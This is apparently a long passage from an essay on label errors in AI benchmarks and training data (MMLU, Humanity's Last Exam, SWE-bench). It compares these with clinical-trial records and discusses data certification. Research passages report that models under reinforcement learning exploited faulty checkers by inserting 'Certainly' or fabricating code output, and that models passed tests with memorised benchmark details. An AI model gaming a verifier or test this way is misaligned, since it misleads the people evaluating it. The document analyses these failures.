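Two disagreements between CTO and an older dataset, TOP, show how hard it is to label trial outcomes. TOP marked one trial as a success although the researchers had stopped it after every patient needed dose delays because of low blood counts. CTO marks it as a failure because it was terminated. That is surely right here, but researchers occasionally stop a trial early because the treatment clearly works. In the other case, CTO records a success for a cancer drug that patients tolerated well, although the best response was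 that the disease stayed stable for at least four weeks. This counts as success if the trial was testing safety, but a user would be wrong to take the label to mean that the drug shrank tumors.

*TrialBench* (2024), a collection of datasets for several prediction tasks, takes its labels for deaths and serious side effects from results posted on the registry, so it has none for trials whose sponsors never posted results. For stopped trials, the developers used GPT to sort the sponsor's explanation into categories such as poor enrollment or safety. They left out the "others" category because it is usually not predictable, but this makes the task easier than the real one.

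Later work can treat these labels as facts. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) used CTO as its "source of truth" for trial outcomes. A good score against CTO shows that one model's predictions of which trials succeeded match another model's labels. To learn how often both are wrong, someone would have to read a random sample of the trials, much as a sampling audit would check drug labels.

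### Tests that experts had already checked

General AI benchmarks don't depend on regulators' records, and many had expert authors or reviewers. Later checks still found many faults:

| Test | What the later check covered | Share found faulty | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A sample that experts re-marked | 6.5% | Too easy to separate leading models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemistry and biology questions without images | 29% | Still prominent, with a separate corrected version |
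| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | 59% | OpenAI no longer reports scores |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks | About 30% | OpenAI no longer recommends it |

These percentages don't rank the tests by quality, because the auditors chose their questions in different ways and counted different faults.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering dozens of school and professional subjects. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an AI system for Arabic, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors. By the time leading models passed 90 percent, they were within a few points of the highest score a model could be expected to reach without cheating. The experts who re-marked a sample of questions for that estimate also made mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025)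 compared their marking of 100 mathematics questions with a separate review and found one question where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The *Jais 3* team checked 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 items. The share removed ranged from 0.6 percent for a test of Arab culture to 18.2 percent for a medical test. The reviewers looked only at questions where at least one strong model's answer differed from the answer key. This is efficient, but it would miss any question where every strong model gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

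Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed it, and they describe how they collected the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tried questions on leading AI models, and only those that the models failed went to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. The developers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

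Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, 500 of them with wrong keys, and AI models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 9,500. The filter keeps 1,900 sound questions and nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer to a faulty question appears to fail. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent, even if no one cheats. Human reviewers then have to find the faults, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

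Image datasets also contain wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40 percent of the labels are wrong in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for models to classify.

The 29 percent figure for HLE comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, and covers answers that conflict with published studies. The exam's developers later checked it themselves and put the rate at 18 percent. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they had already removed errors that the public reported through a reward program and finalized the list of 2,500 questions in April 2025. In September 2026, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) still reported wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 physics questions.

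In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, AI models attempted it repeatedly, and another group of experts decided what to do with it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143. They couldn't establish whether the other 689 questions and their answers were valid, so they published those separately with a note on the kind of specialist needed. Some of the corrections changed only the written explanation, which doesn't count toward a model's score, so they don't show that 46 percent of the answers were wrong.

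Scores rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the corrected exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer. Most of the team work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison, but Qwen's gain was near the middle of the range. A more serious concern is that AI models helped identify the faults, so some corrections may have shifted the answer key toward answers that models tend to give.

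SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in real software, then runs automatic tests on the fix the model writes. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500 for this version, which it released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4 percent of these problems had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

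That is 82 faulty problems, or 16.4 percent of the full 500, even if the other 362 had no faults. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best reported score had reached 80.9 percent, after rising only six points in six months, so much of the remaining gap to 100 percent was probably due to faults in the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. These tasks don't measure skill properly, and some have tests so loose that an incomplete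 repair passes.

Official records still have one advantage over benchmarks like these because the law requires someone to correct them. A benchmark's developers can leave known errors in place, sometimes to keep new scores comparable with old ones. Others revise their benchmarks. According to *Jais 3*, the developers of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, changed 28 of its 89 tasks between versions.

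### What a faulty key does to a score

Let *a* be the probability that a model answers a question correctly, *e* the probability that the key is wrong, and *p* the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If these are independent, the measured score is:

**score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ep**

The model earns a point when it and the key are both right, or when both are wrong in the same way. With *a* = 0.98, *e* = 0.06 and *p* = 0.3, the score is 0.9212 + 0.0004, or about 92 percent. Here is the same key applied to models of different ability:

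| True accuracy | Measured score | Share of answers marked wrong that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 6% |
| 80% | 75.6% | 20% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 75% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 100% |

The weak model loses two points and the 98 percent model loses almost six. More importantly, most of the strong model's apparent failures will be errors in the answer key, so a developer who tries to correct them could make the model worse. This is why a 6 percent error rate matters far more now than it did when models scored 50 percent on MMLU.

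Under independence, a faulty key lowers scores but doesn't change which of two models ranks higher if they share the same *p*. HLE's corrected scores fit this fairly well. Seven models kept the same order after the corrections, except that one tie disappeared. The scores also give a rough upper limit for *p*. GPT-5.2 scored 14.4 percent on the altered questions with the original key and 52.5 percent with the corrected one. If every original answer had been wrong, about 30 percent of the model's wrong answers would have matched the original key. The same calculation gives limits of about 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The true values are lower, because some of these questions had a correct answer but a faulty problem statement.

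The assumption fails if a model has learned the answer key's mistakes, for example from training data with the same source. Such a model can outscore one that answers every question correctly. Errors concentrated in one subject can also change how models rank, and *Jais 3* cites evidence that this happened in the worst-affected parts of MMLU.

Error rates can also be high when questions are not chosen for difficulty. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found likely errors in 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6 percent) in a test of medical calculations. GPT-4 had extracted some of the figures behind the answers, and in one case it seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin. A similar model might make the same mistakes and be marked correct. The AI auditor that flagged the 279 answers could also be wrong, though physicians agreed with it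 in all seven cases they reviewed.

### Why shared errors do more harm in training

Random errors slow a model's learning, while systematic errors can teach it something false. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics and code. The model answers a question several times, and a program checks each attempt, usually against a stored answer. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

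Suppose the checking program randomly rejects 20 percent of right answers and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones. Right answers still earn a reward 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), if errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.6 here. The model learns more slowly but in the right direction. Unlike random mistakes, mistakes that depend on a word or format in the answer are ones the model can learn to cause.

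Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on two small models learning to add and subtract decimals. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could introduce errors of a chosen kind and measure true accuracy throughout:

| Error in the checking program | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final level |
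| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

With "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to otherwise correct reasoning. With "python", they wrote imitation computer code and made up its output. When the program accepted close answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth training step, so training put little pressure on the models to improve. The overall error rate did not reliably predict the damage. In one comparison, a set of errors mostly on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a larger set spread evenly on both sides only limited the model's improvement.

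*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the error rate constant and varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. This resembles the difference between scattered tagging mistakes and the cash-flow layout errors that one service provider repeated for many clients. A model rewarded for matching companies' tags would learn the provider's mistake much more easily than the same number of unrelated ones.

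An error in a stored answer also lasts longer than the random mistakes in many experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that earlier work found little damage from randomly reversing up to 15 percent of rewards, but that those experiments drew new errors on each pass through the data. A wrong answer in a dataset stays the same on every pass, so the program marks the model wrong each time it solves that question correctly.

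Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from answers that were all wrong as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that dataset and found that at least 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those and trained on the rest, accuracy was 8 to 10 percent lower than with correct answers. Even when only a tenth of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 percent lower.

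Some of the damage probably occurred because the wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes. The model already tended to produce them, and it earned rewards more than twice as often as when it trained on correct answers, so *p* in the formula was high.

The finding that random errors do little harm applies when most rewards are correct. When Zhu and Kang replaced every stored answer with a random number, the model ended up worse than before training. Such a key almost never rewards a right answer, so no useful signal remains to outweigh the errors.

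Their most practical test used real human errors. BIRD is a dataset of questions paired with database commands that answer them. Zhu and Kang took a random sample of 600 pairs, had one researcher correct each and another check the correction, and changed 372 of them. Five models, some very large, were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original pairs than on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for label errors didn't reliably help. A 62 percent error rate is extreme, so the loss from a typical official dataset would presumably be smaller, but the experiment shows that ordinary human mistakes don't simply cancel out.

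### Choosing which scores to publish

AI companies can select favorable results much as researchers can. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

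A company that does this would benefit from chance alone. Suppose it enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 10 points. The best of the ten will average about 1,315. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points. On a chess-style scale like the Arena's, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them. The paper also reports a test on the real site, where entering several versions gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

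A company that tests ten private versions of a model and publishes only the best score is closer to a sponsor that runs ten trials and reports one than to a trial team that picks among ten outcomes, because all ten versions face the same test. Outcome switching is more like running many benchmarks on one model and deciding afterward which to feature in the announcement. Each extra version or outcome still gives another chance at a favorable result, and a reader who sees only the best one can't correct for the others.

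Changing a benchmark can be legitimate, as can changing a trial outcome. OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, explained why and published examples of the faults, which is roughly what CONSORT asks of researchers who change an outcome. But OpenAI had already seen its own scores, and a developer with a leading model benefits if people blame the test for the model's failures. Still, OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, and it later withdrew its support for the replacement too. Panda similarly disclosed that it left a Gemini model out of the main comparison because 40 of the model's 108 requests had failed.

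A benchmark can also give misleadingly high scores if its answers leak into training data. OpenAI found that each leading model it checked could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the instructions for at least some SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the automatic tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. A leak can therefore hide a faulty test, because the model can pass by using memorized details that the instructions leave unclear. HLE's developers keep a private set of questions to check for suspiciously high scores on the public ones.

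A model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers. Clinical trials have no good equivalent of this problem, since patients can't lower their blood pressure by reading the trial's protocol. It can happen unintentionally, because developers collect training data from public websites that contain the solutions.

AI benchmarks also differ from trials in ways that favor AI. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model in hours, but they can't cheaply repeat a trial that took five years and thousands of patients. A company that tests ten versions and releases the best one may also give customers a better product, even if its score is somewhat inflated, whereas switching which outcome a trial reports does nothing to improve the drug.

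In another respect, AI results are harder to check. Goldacre and colleagues used researchers' published plans to show that the researchers had switched outcomes. AI developers generally have no legal duty to list their tests in advance, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a company omitted a benchmark because it was faulty, because the score was poor or because nobody ran it. The FDA had a list of trials that should have reported results, so it could report that 29.6 percent of them were missing results. No comparable list exists for private AI tests.

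## What would certification of AI data have to include?

In late 2026, most of the main public schemes for AI data deal with where the data came from or how an organization should manage it. None of them certifies that the entries in a general training or test set are true. A useful certificate would also have to state which source auditors checked the entries against, how many they checked and when, and who must correct any mistakes found later.

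### What the existing schemes cover

| Scheme | Discloses where the data came from? | Sets a quality procedure? | Vouches that entries are true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Yes, in broad terms | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes, in broader terms | No | No |
| Croissant | Yes, if the publisher fills in the fields | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Not to the public | Yes | No |
| FDA pathology dataset | Yes | Yes | Only as expert opinion |
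| NIST hidden tests | Partly | Yes, for the testing | No, NIST vouches for the scores |

The European Union has the most detailed disclosure law. Since August 2, 2025, companies that release a general-purpose AI model there have had to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* requires them to list large public datasets and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, and to disclose any use of customers' data. If they train the model further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. For models released before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

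A company could truthfully disclose that it trained a model on SEC filings without having checked any of the figures in them. The European Commission will not audit the content of companies' public summaries of their training data, though it can act on complaints, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. No single registry holds the summaries, but Kieran Maynard collects them in an unofficial database and cautions that every figure in them is self-reported and unaudited.

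Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, got 93 percent for transparency, and Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33 percent. Microsoft answered the template's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

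By August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, there were many more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also found obvious gaps in them. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so nobody could look up which pages their models had learned from.

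California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to cover 12 topics about their training data, including its sources and whether and why they cleaned it (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). They don't have to report how many errors remained. The law asks for a "high-level" summary without defining the term (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic kept their first disclosures general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI has sued to block the law. A judge refused to suspend it in March, and an appeals court heard the case on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28.

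Croissant is a metadata format released in 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Dataset websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support it. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files, fields, license and creators in a form that software can read. Software can use the file to check that a field called "dose_mg" contains numbers, but not that the doses are correct.

The five main parts of ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, appeared in 2024 and 2025. They define measures such as accuracy and completeness and describe how an organization should plan, monitor and document its work on data. The organization largely decides what level of quality is acceptable, so two companies could follow the same procedure even if one accepts an error rate of 1 percent and the other accepts 10 percent.

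The FDA has come closer to checking the answers themselves. Its scientists began a project, high-throughput truthing, to build a test set for AI that reads images of breast tumors. Several pathologists look at the same piece of tissue and independently estimate how densely immune cells fill it, so a user can see how much experts disagree. The team planned to submit the dataset to an FDA program that qualifies tools for evaluating medical devices. Qualification applies to a stated use, which makes it a better model for certification than a general seal of approval.

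The US standards institute, NIST, keeps some of its test data hidden. In its long-running face recognition tests, developers submit software and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. This keeps developers from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders have to trust NIST's labels.

### Revising the answer key before scoring

Experts make mistakes, so a certificate needs a procedure for changing answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a paper from Amazon and two universities, tested one called audit-then-score. They used it on long research reports written by AI systems. The models under test had to decide whether the scientific literature supported each claim in a report, and the key gave a verdict and a written reason for each one. The method has four steps:

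1. A model gives its own verdict on every claim.
2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits evidence and a written argument.
3. An auditor, either a human expert or another AI system, compares this argument with the reason in the key and changes the key if the new argument is stronger.
4. The maintainers release the revised key as a new version and score the model against it.

To measure whether the key improved, the researchers recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialties. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, most of which were real sentences with an error inserted. The students first worked alone, then audited challenges from three increasingly capable AI systems.

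| Stage | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the original labeling. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the gain to the easier task, since an auditor compares two arguments instead of starting from scratch. The students also returned to the same claims in each round, which may explain some of the improvement.

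Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. When the researchers recalculated the results with only three-quarters of the disputes audited, accuracy was still 89.5 percent. With a quarter audited, it was 76.2 percent.

The method is weakest when the model and the key make the same mistake, because there is no dispute to audit. For 11 percent of the hidden claims, the student and the AI system were both wrong, and the students corrected none of these. In another 3 percent, a student replaced a right answer with the system's wrong one. These figures seem to come from the first audit, since they add up to its overall accuracy.

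A model that helps revise an answer key may score higher against it as a result. Amazon's fact checker, DeepFact-Eval, was the challenger in the last two rounds. It then scored 83.4 percent on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1 percent for the best rival. Some of that lead may exist because the revisions moved the key toward its answers. But no rival beat it on the hidden claims either, and the researchers had set the answers to those claims independently. To limit how far a key can drift this way, Huang and colleagues plan a new expert audit whenever revisions have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts.

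An auditor also can't assume that a capable model is usually right when it disagrees with an answer key. When DeepFact-Eval disagreed with an older dataset called ExpertQA, experts who couldn't see either answer agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 of 30 sampled cases. For another dataset, SciFact, the researchers first set aside 12 labels that SciFact's own evidence didn't support. The experts then preferred DeepFact-Eval's explanation in only four of the ten cases they could resolve.

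### Tests written by government agencies

In *AI-Ready Data*, USAFacts, a nonpartisan group that makes government data easier to use, proposes that agencies write tests for AI. Each agency would define what counts as a good answer to questions about its data, publish a test set, regularly run leading models on it and tell developers what the models got wrong.

Agencies are well placed to write hard questions because they know how people misread their data. SEC staff, for example, could ask about public float, which some companies tag with the wrong date. But USAFacts suggests that developers use the same question sets for both testing and fine-tuning (further training), which would make the scores misleading. An agency could avoid this by publishing some questions for training and keeping others hidden for testing.

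The test's answers would also come from the agency's own records, so any errors in those records would carry over. For example, an FDA test in 2023 might have marked a model wrong for correctly answering that generic Voltaren no longer belonged on the prescription list. USAFacts reports no trial of its proposal, so the case for it rests on analogy.

### What a clean sample of 299 entries shows

Suppose an auditor draws 299 records at random from a million drug records, compares each with the approved label and finds no errors. If 1 percent of the million records were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones would be 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. If the error rate were higher, that chance would be lower. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent.

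To rule out an error rate of *p*, the auditor needs a clean sample of ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) entries, rounded up:

| Error rate to rule out | Entries to check, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 299 entries are also enough for a hundred million records. But a dataset of a million records that passes this audit could still contain almost 10,000 errors. If the auditor finds one error among the 299, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

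The calculation holds only if the producer can't choose among several audits. A producer could commission ten and publish only the best, much as researchers can pick the outcome that worked. A dataset with a 1 percent error rate would then have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one sample with no errors. Auditors should therefore register each audit publicly before they draw the sample.

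Many of a dataset's rare entries can be wrong without raising the overall error rate much. Suppose 2,000 of the million records are boxed warnings, half of those are wrong, and every other record is right. The overall error rate is only 0.1 percent, and a sample of 299 records would contain no errors about 74 percent of the time. More than half the time, it would contain no boxed warnings at all. The certificate would correctly give an error rate below 1 percent, even though half of the most serious warnings in the dataset were wrong. The remedy is to draw a separate sample from each category in which errors could do serious harm, such as 299 boxed warnings.

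An auditor who wants to find errors, rather than estimate their number, can do better than choosing questions at random. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions from a medical test that 12 models had taken. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, then examined every question Claude had flagged. Of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 had a doubtful answer key. The rate was far higher among 94 questions on which every model was marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer, with the reviewer upholding Claude's flag on 59 of them.

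*BioEVAL* (2026) similarly asked experts to recheck 40 questions from a bioengineering test: the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models got right. Neither audit gives an error rate for its whole test, because the auditors chose most or all of the questions for their unusual results. The medical audit also relied on AI judgment, so it may have shared some of the models' mistakes. Software can also reduce the work by choosing which items people should label, as NIST's *Active Evaluation Software for Selection of Ground Truth Labels* (2020) does when it estimates a system's accuracy.

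These calculations assume that auditors recognize every error they see. If an auditor notices only 60 percent of errors, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7 percent, and ruling out 1 percent takes 498 entries. If the auditor misunderstands a definition in the same way as the producer, no sample size will reveal the resulting errors. The students in the Amazon study were very confident in their first answers, even though they got almost 40 percent of the hidden claims wrong. Certifiers should therefore also test their auditors with hidden entries whose correct answers are known, although this measures only how well auditors catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

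A certificate for a test set should also cover the scoring software, because checking the answers can miss a fault in how the test presents or scores them. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes software for a test called TruthfulQA that always listed the correct answers first. A model that tends to favor the first options would get an inflated score, and in one run a Qwen model scored 100 percent.

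### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Automatic checks at entry are supported by some of the best evidence, since the first free XBRL rules probably caused much of the 64 percent fall in the errors they tested for. A certifier should require such checks and publish the rules, so that users know which mistakes could still get through.

A permanent version history helps people detect changes. Without the registries' old entries, Holst and colleagues would have missed about a quarter of the trials with a changed outcome. The history doesn't seem to stop researchers from making changes, and few readers look at it. For AI data, anyone who publishes a score should state which version of the test they used, as Huang and colleagues require for their own test.

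None of the three American regimes routinely has outsiders check a random sample of records, so the case for independent sampling rests partly on an analogy with financial audits. European auditors do check companies' tags, but nobody has measured how much this reduces errors. The best evidence is Zhu and Kang's finding that models learned better from a random sample of database questions once people had corrected it. But their experiment measured the benefit of correcting data, which certification alone would not provide.

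Hidden test questions have no real counterpart in the three regimes, which exist to publish information. OpenAI found that models had memorized parts of a coding test, which is a good reason to hide some questions, but memorization doesn't always visibly affect scores. *CleanScore* (2026) took 200 questions from each of two older benchmarks, wrote two new versions of each question, and gave the originals and rewrites to five models. It set in advance how large a gap between scores on the originals and rewrites would count as evidence of an advantage on the public questions, and no model's gap was that large on either benchmark. A study of this size could easily miss a small advantage.

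When a certifier hides questions, outsiders can't report errors in them. It could publish each year's hidden questions after replacing them, so that the public could check past scores.

In Amazon's experiment, a public channel for corrections had a measured effect, although AI systems raised the disputes and experts only settled them. Corrections can be ignored when nobody has to respond. Medical journals, for example, did not publish most of the Oxford team's letters about outcome switching. A certifier should therefore decide each dispute by a deadline and publish its reasons, including when it rejects a correction.

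The argument for giving certification an expiry date rests mostly on an analogy with drug labels. Labels gain warnings for years after approval, and some expert classifications based on them have gone out of date. But a renewal deadline is not enough if the producer only has to sign a form. Manufacturers had to certify their FDA listings every year, yet obsolete prescription labels stayed in use. Renewal should require a new sample, and the interval should depend on the subject, because the label of a new cancer drug often changes while a company's revenue for a past quarter seldom does.

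Penalties have the weakest direct evidence. The FDA has apparently never fined anyone for missing trial results, though one formal notice led a company to submit its results within a day. Europe may soon provide a better test. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the recent delay to other parts of the Act did not affect this power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the most advanced models, though, regulators regard talks with companies as "a first tool of choice", according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

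The number of summaries the Dublin researchers could assess rose from five in January to 39 in August, as fines approached. The increase is encouraging but hard to interpret, because companies also released new models in those months. The AI Accountability Lab still lists models from Google, Anthropic and Amazon among those whose summaries it could not find. A private certifier can penalize a producer more simply, by withdrawing its certificate without going to court, but this hurts the producer only if customers care about the certificate.

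### Who certifies and who pays

A regulator can demand documents and doesn't depend on the producer for its income, but it may have neither the staff nor the will to check much. The FDA sends about 40 warnings a year about missing trial results, although thousands of trials appear to be overdue, and the SEC declined to require audits of tags. A regulator also has a conflict of interest when a dataset comes from its own records, because a harsh verdict would reflect badly on the agency.

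An auditor paid by the producer can hire more staff as demand grows, but the producer may choose the most lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later failed.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about a trial outcome, but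 the study is strong evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the result.

Users have the most to gain from accurate data, but if everyone can read a certificate, each user would rather let the others pay for it. Charging for access would solve this at the expense of small users. XBRL US's Data Quality Committee instead raised money from filing agents and software companies, whose customers were making many of the errors. The largest users of AI data are the companies that build models, and they may prefer an answer key that favors their own models.

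It would probably be best for producers to pay into a common fund and for a separate body, with users and regulators on its board, to choose the auditors at random. The cost could be modest. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in Amazon's benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim, and the outside experts earned an average of $30 an hour. At that pace and rate, checking 299 entries would take about 125 hours and cost less than $4,000. Comparing a dose with a label should usually be quicker than checking a scientific claim, but specialist doctors would charge far more than $30 an hour.

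### Can an official seal make errors permanent?

Certification could make a dataset's mistakes harder to correct. If every developer tests models on the same certified dataset, each has a reason to train its models to repeat the dataset's mistakes. People may also stop checking data once it is certified. Unlike an error in one company's drug label, which affects one product, an error in a certified dataset could end up in every model.

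Supporters of certification can reply that developers already rely on shared benchmarks with many known errors, and that a certificate with an expiry date and a dispute procedure would at least make somebody responsible for correcting them. This argument is persuasive if the certifier does revise its answers. Keeping the rejected answer and the arguments on both sides also helps, because a later auditor can then reopen the question without starting again.

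A more political objection is that governments could decide what AI systems treat as true. The danger is real even for ordinary statistics. From 2007 to 2015, Argentina's government published inflation figures far below private estimates, and in 2011 it fined economists who published their own. The economists' more accurate figures would have counted as wrong in an official test set from those years.

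Certification could cover only whether an entry matches a named source on a given date. A certifier could then confirm that Argentina's statistics office had reported a certain rate of inflation without endorsing that figure. This works only if the source and date stay attached to the entry. If a developer removes them before training, the model learns the official figure as a plain fact. Letting competing certifiers publish conflicting answers is a stronger protection, though it makes it harder to compare models on a single score.

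American courts may also limit what a government can require. In its case against California, xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, and it wants the court to apply the strictest constitutional test. California replies that the required summaries are factual disclosures about a product. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, supports the law and argues in its brief for a less strict test (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*). Lawfare notes that the decision may influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

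The California case concerns only what developers must disclose about their data. A law requiring AI models to give the government's answers would be much harder to defend as a factual product disclosure. A voluntary certificate would avoid most of these constitutional problems, but producers with bad data could choose not to apply.
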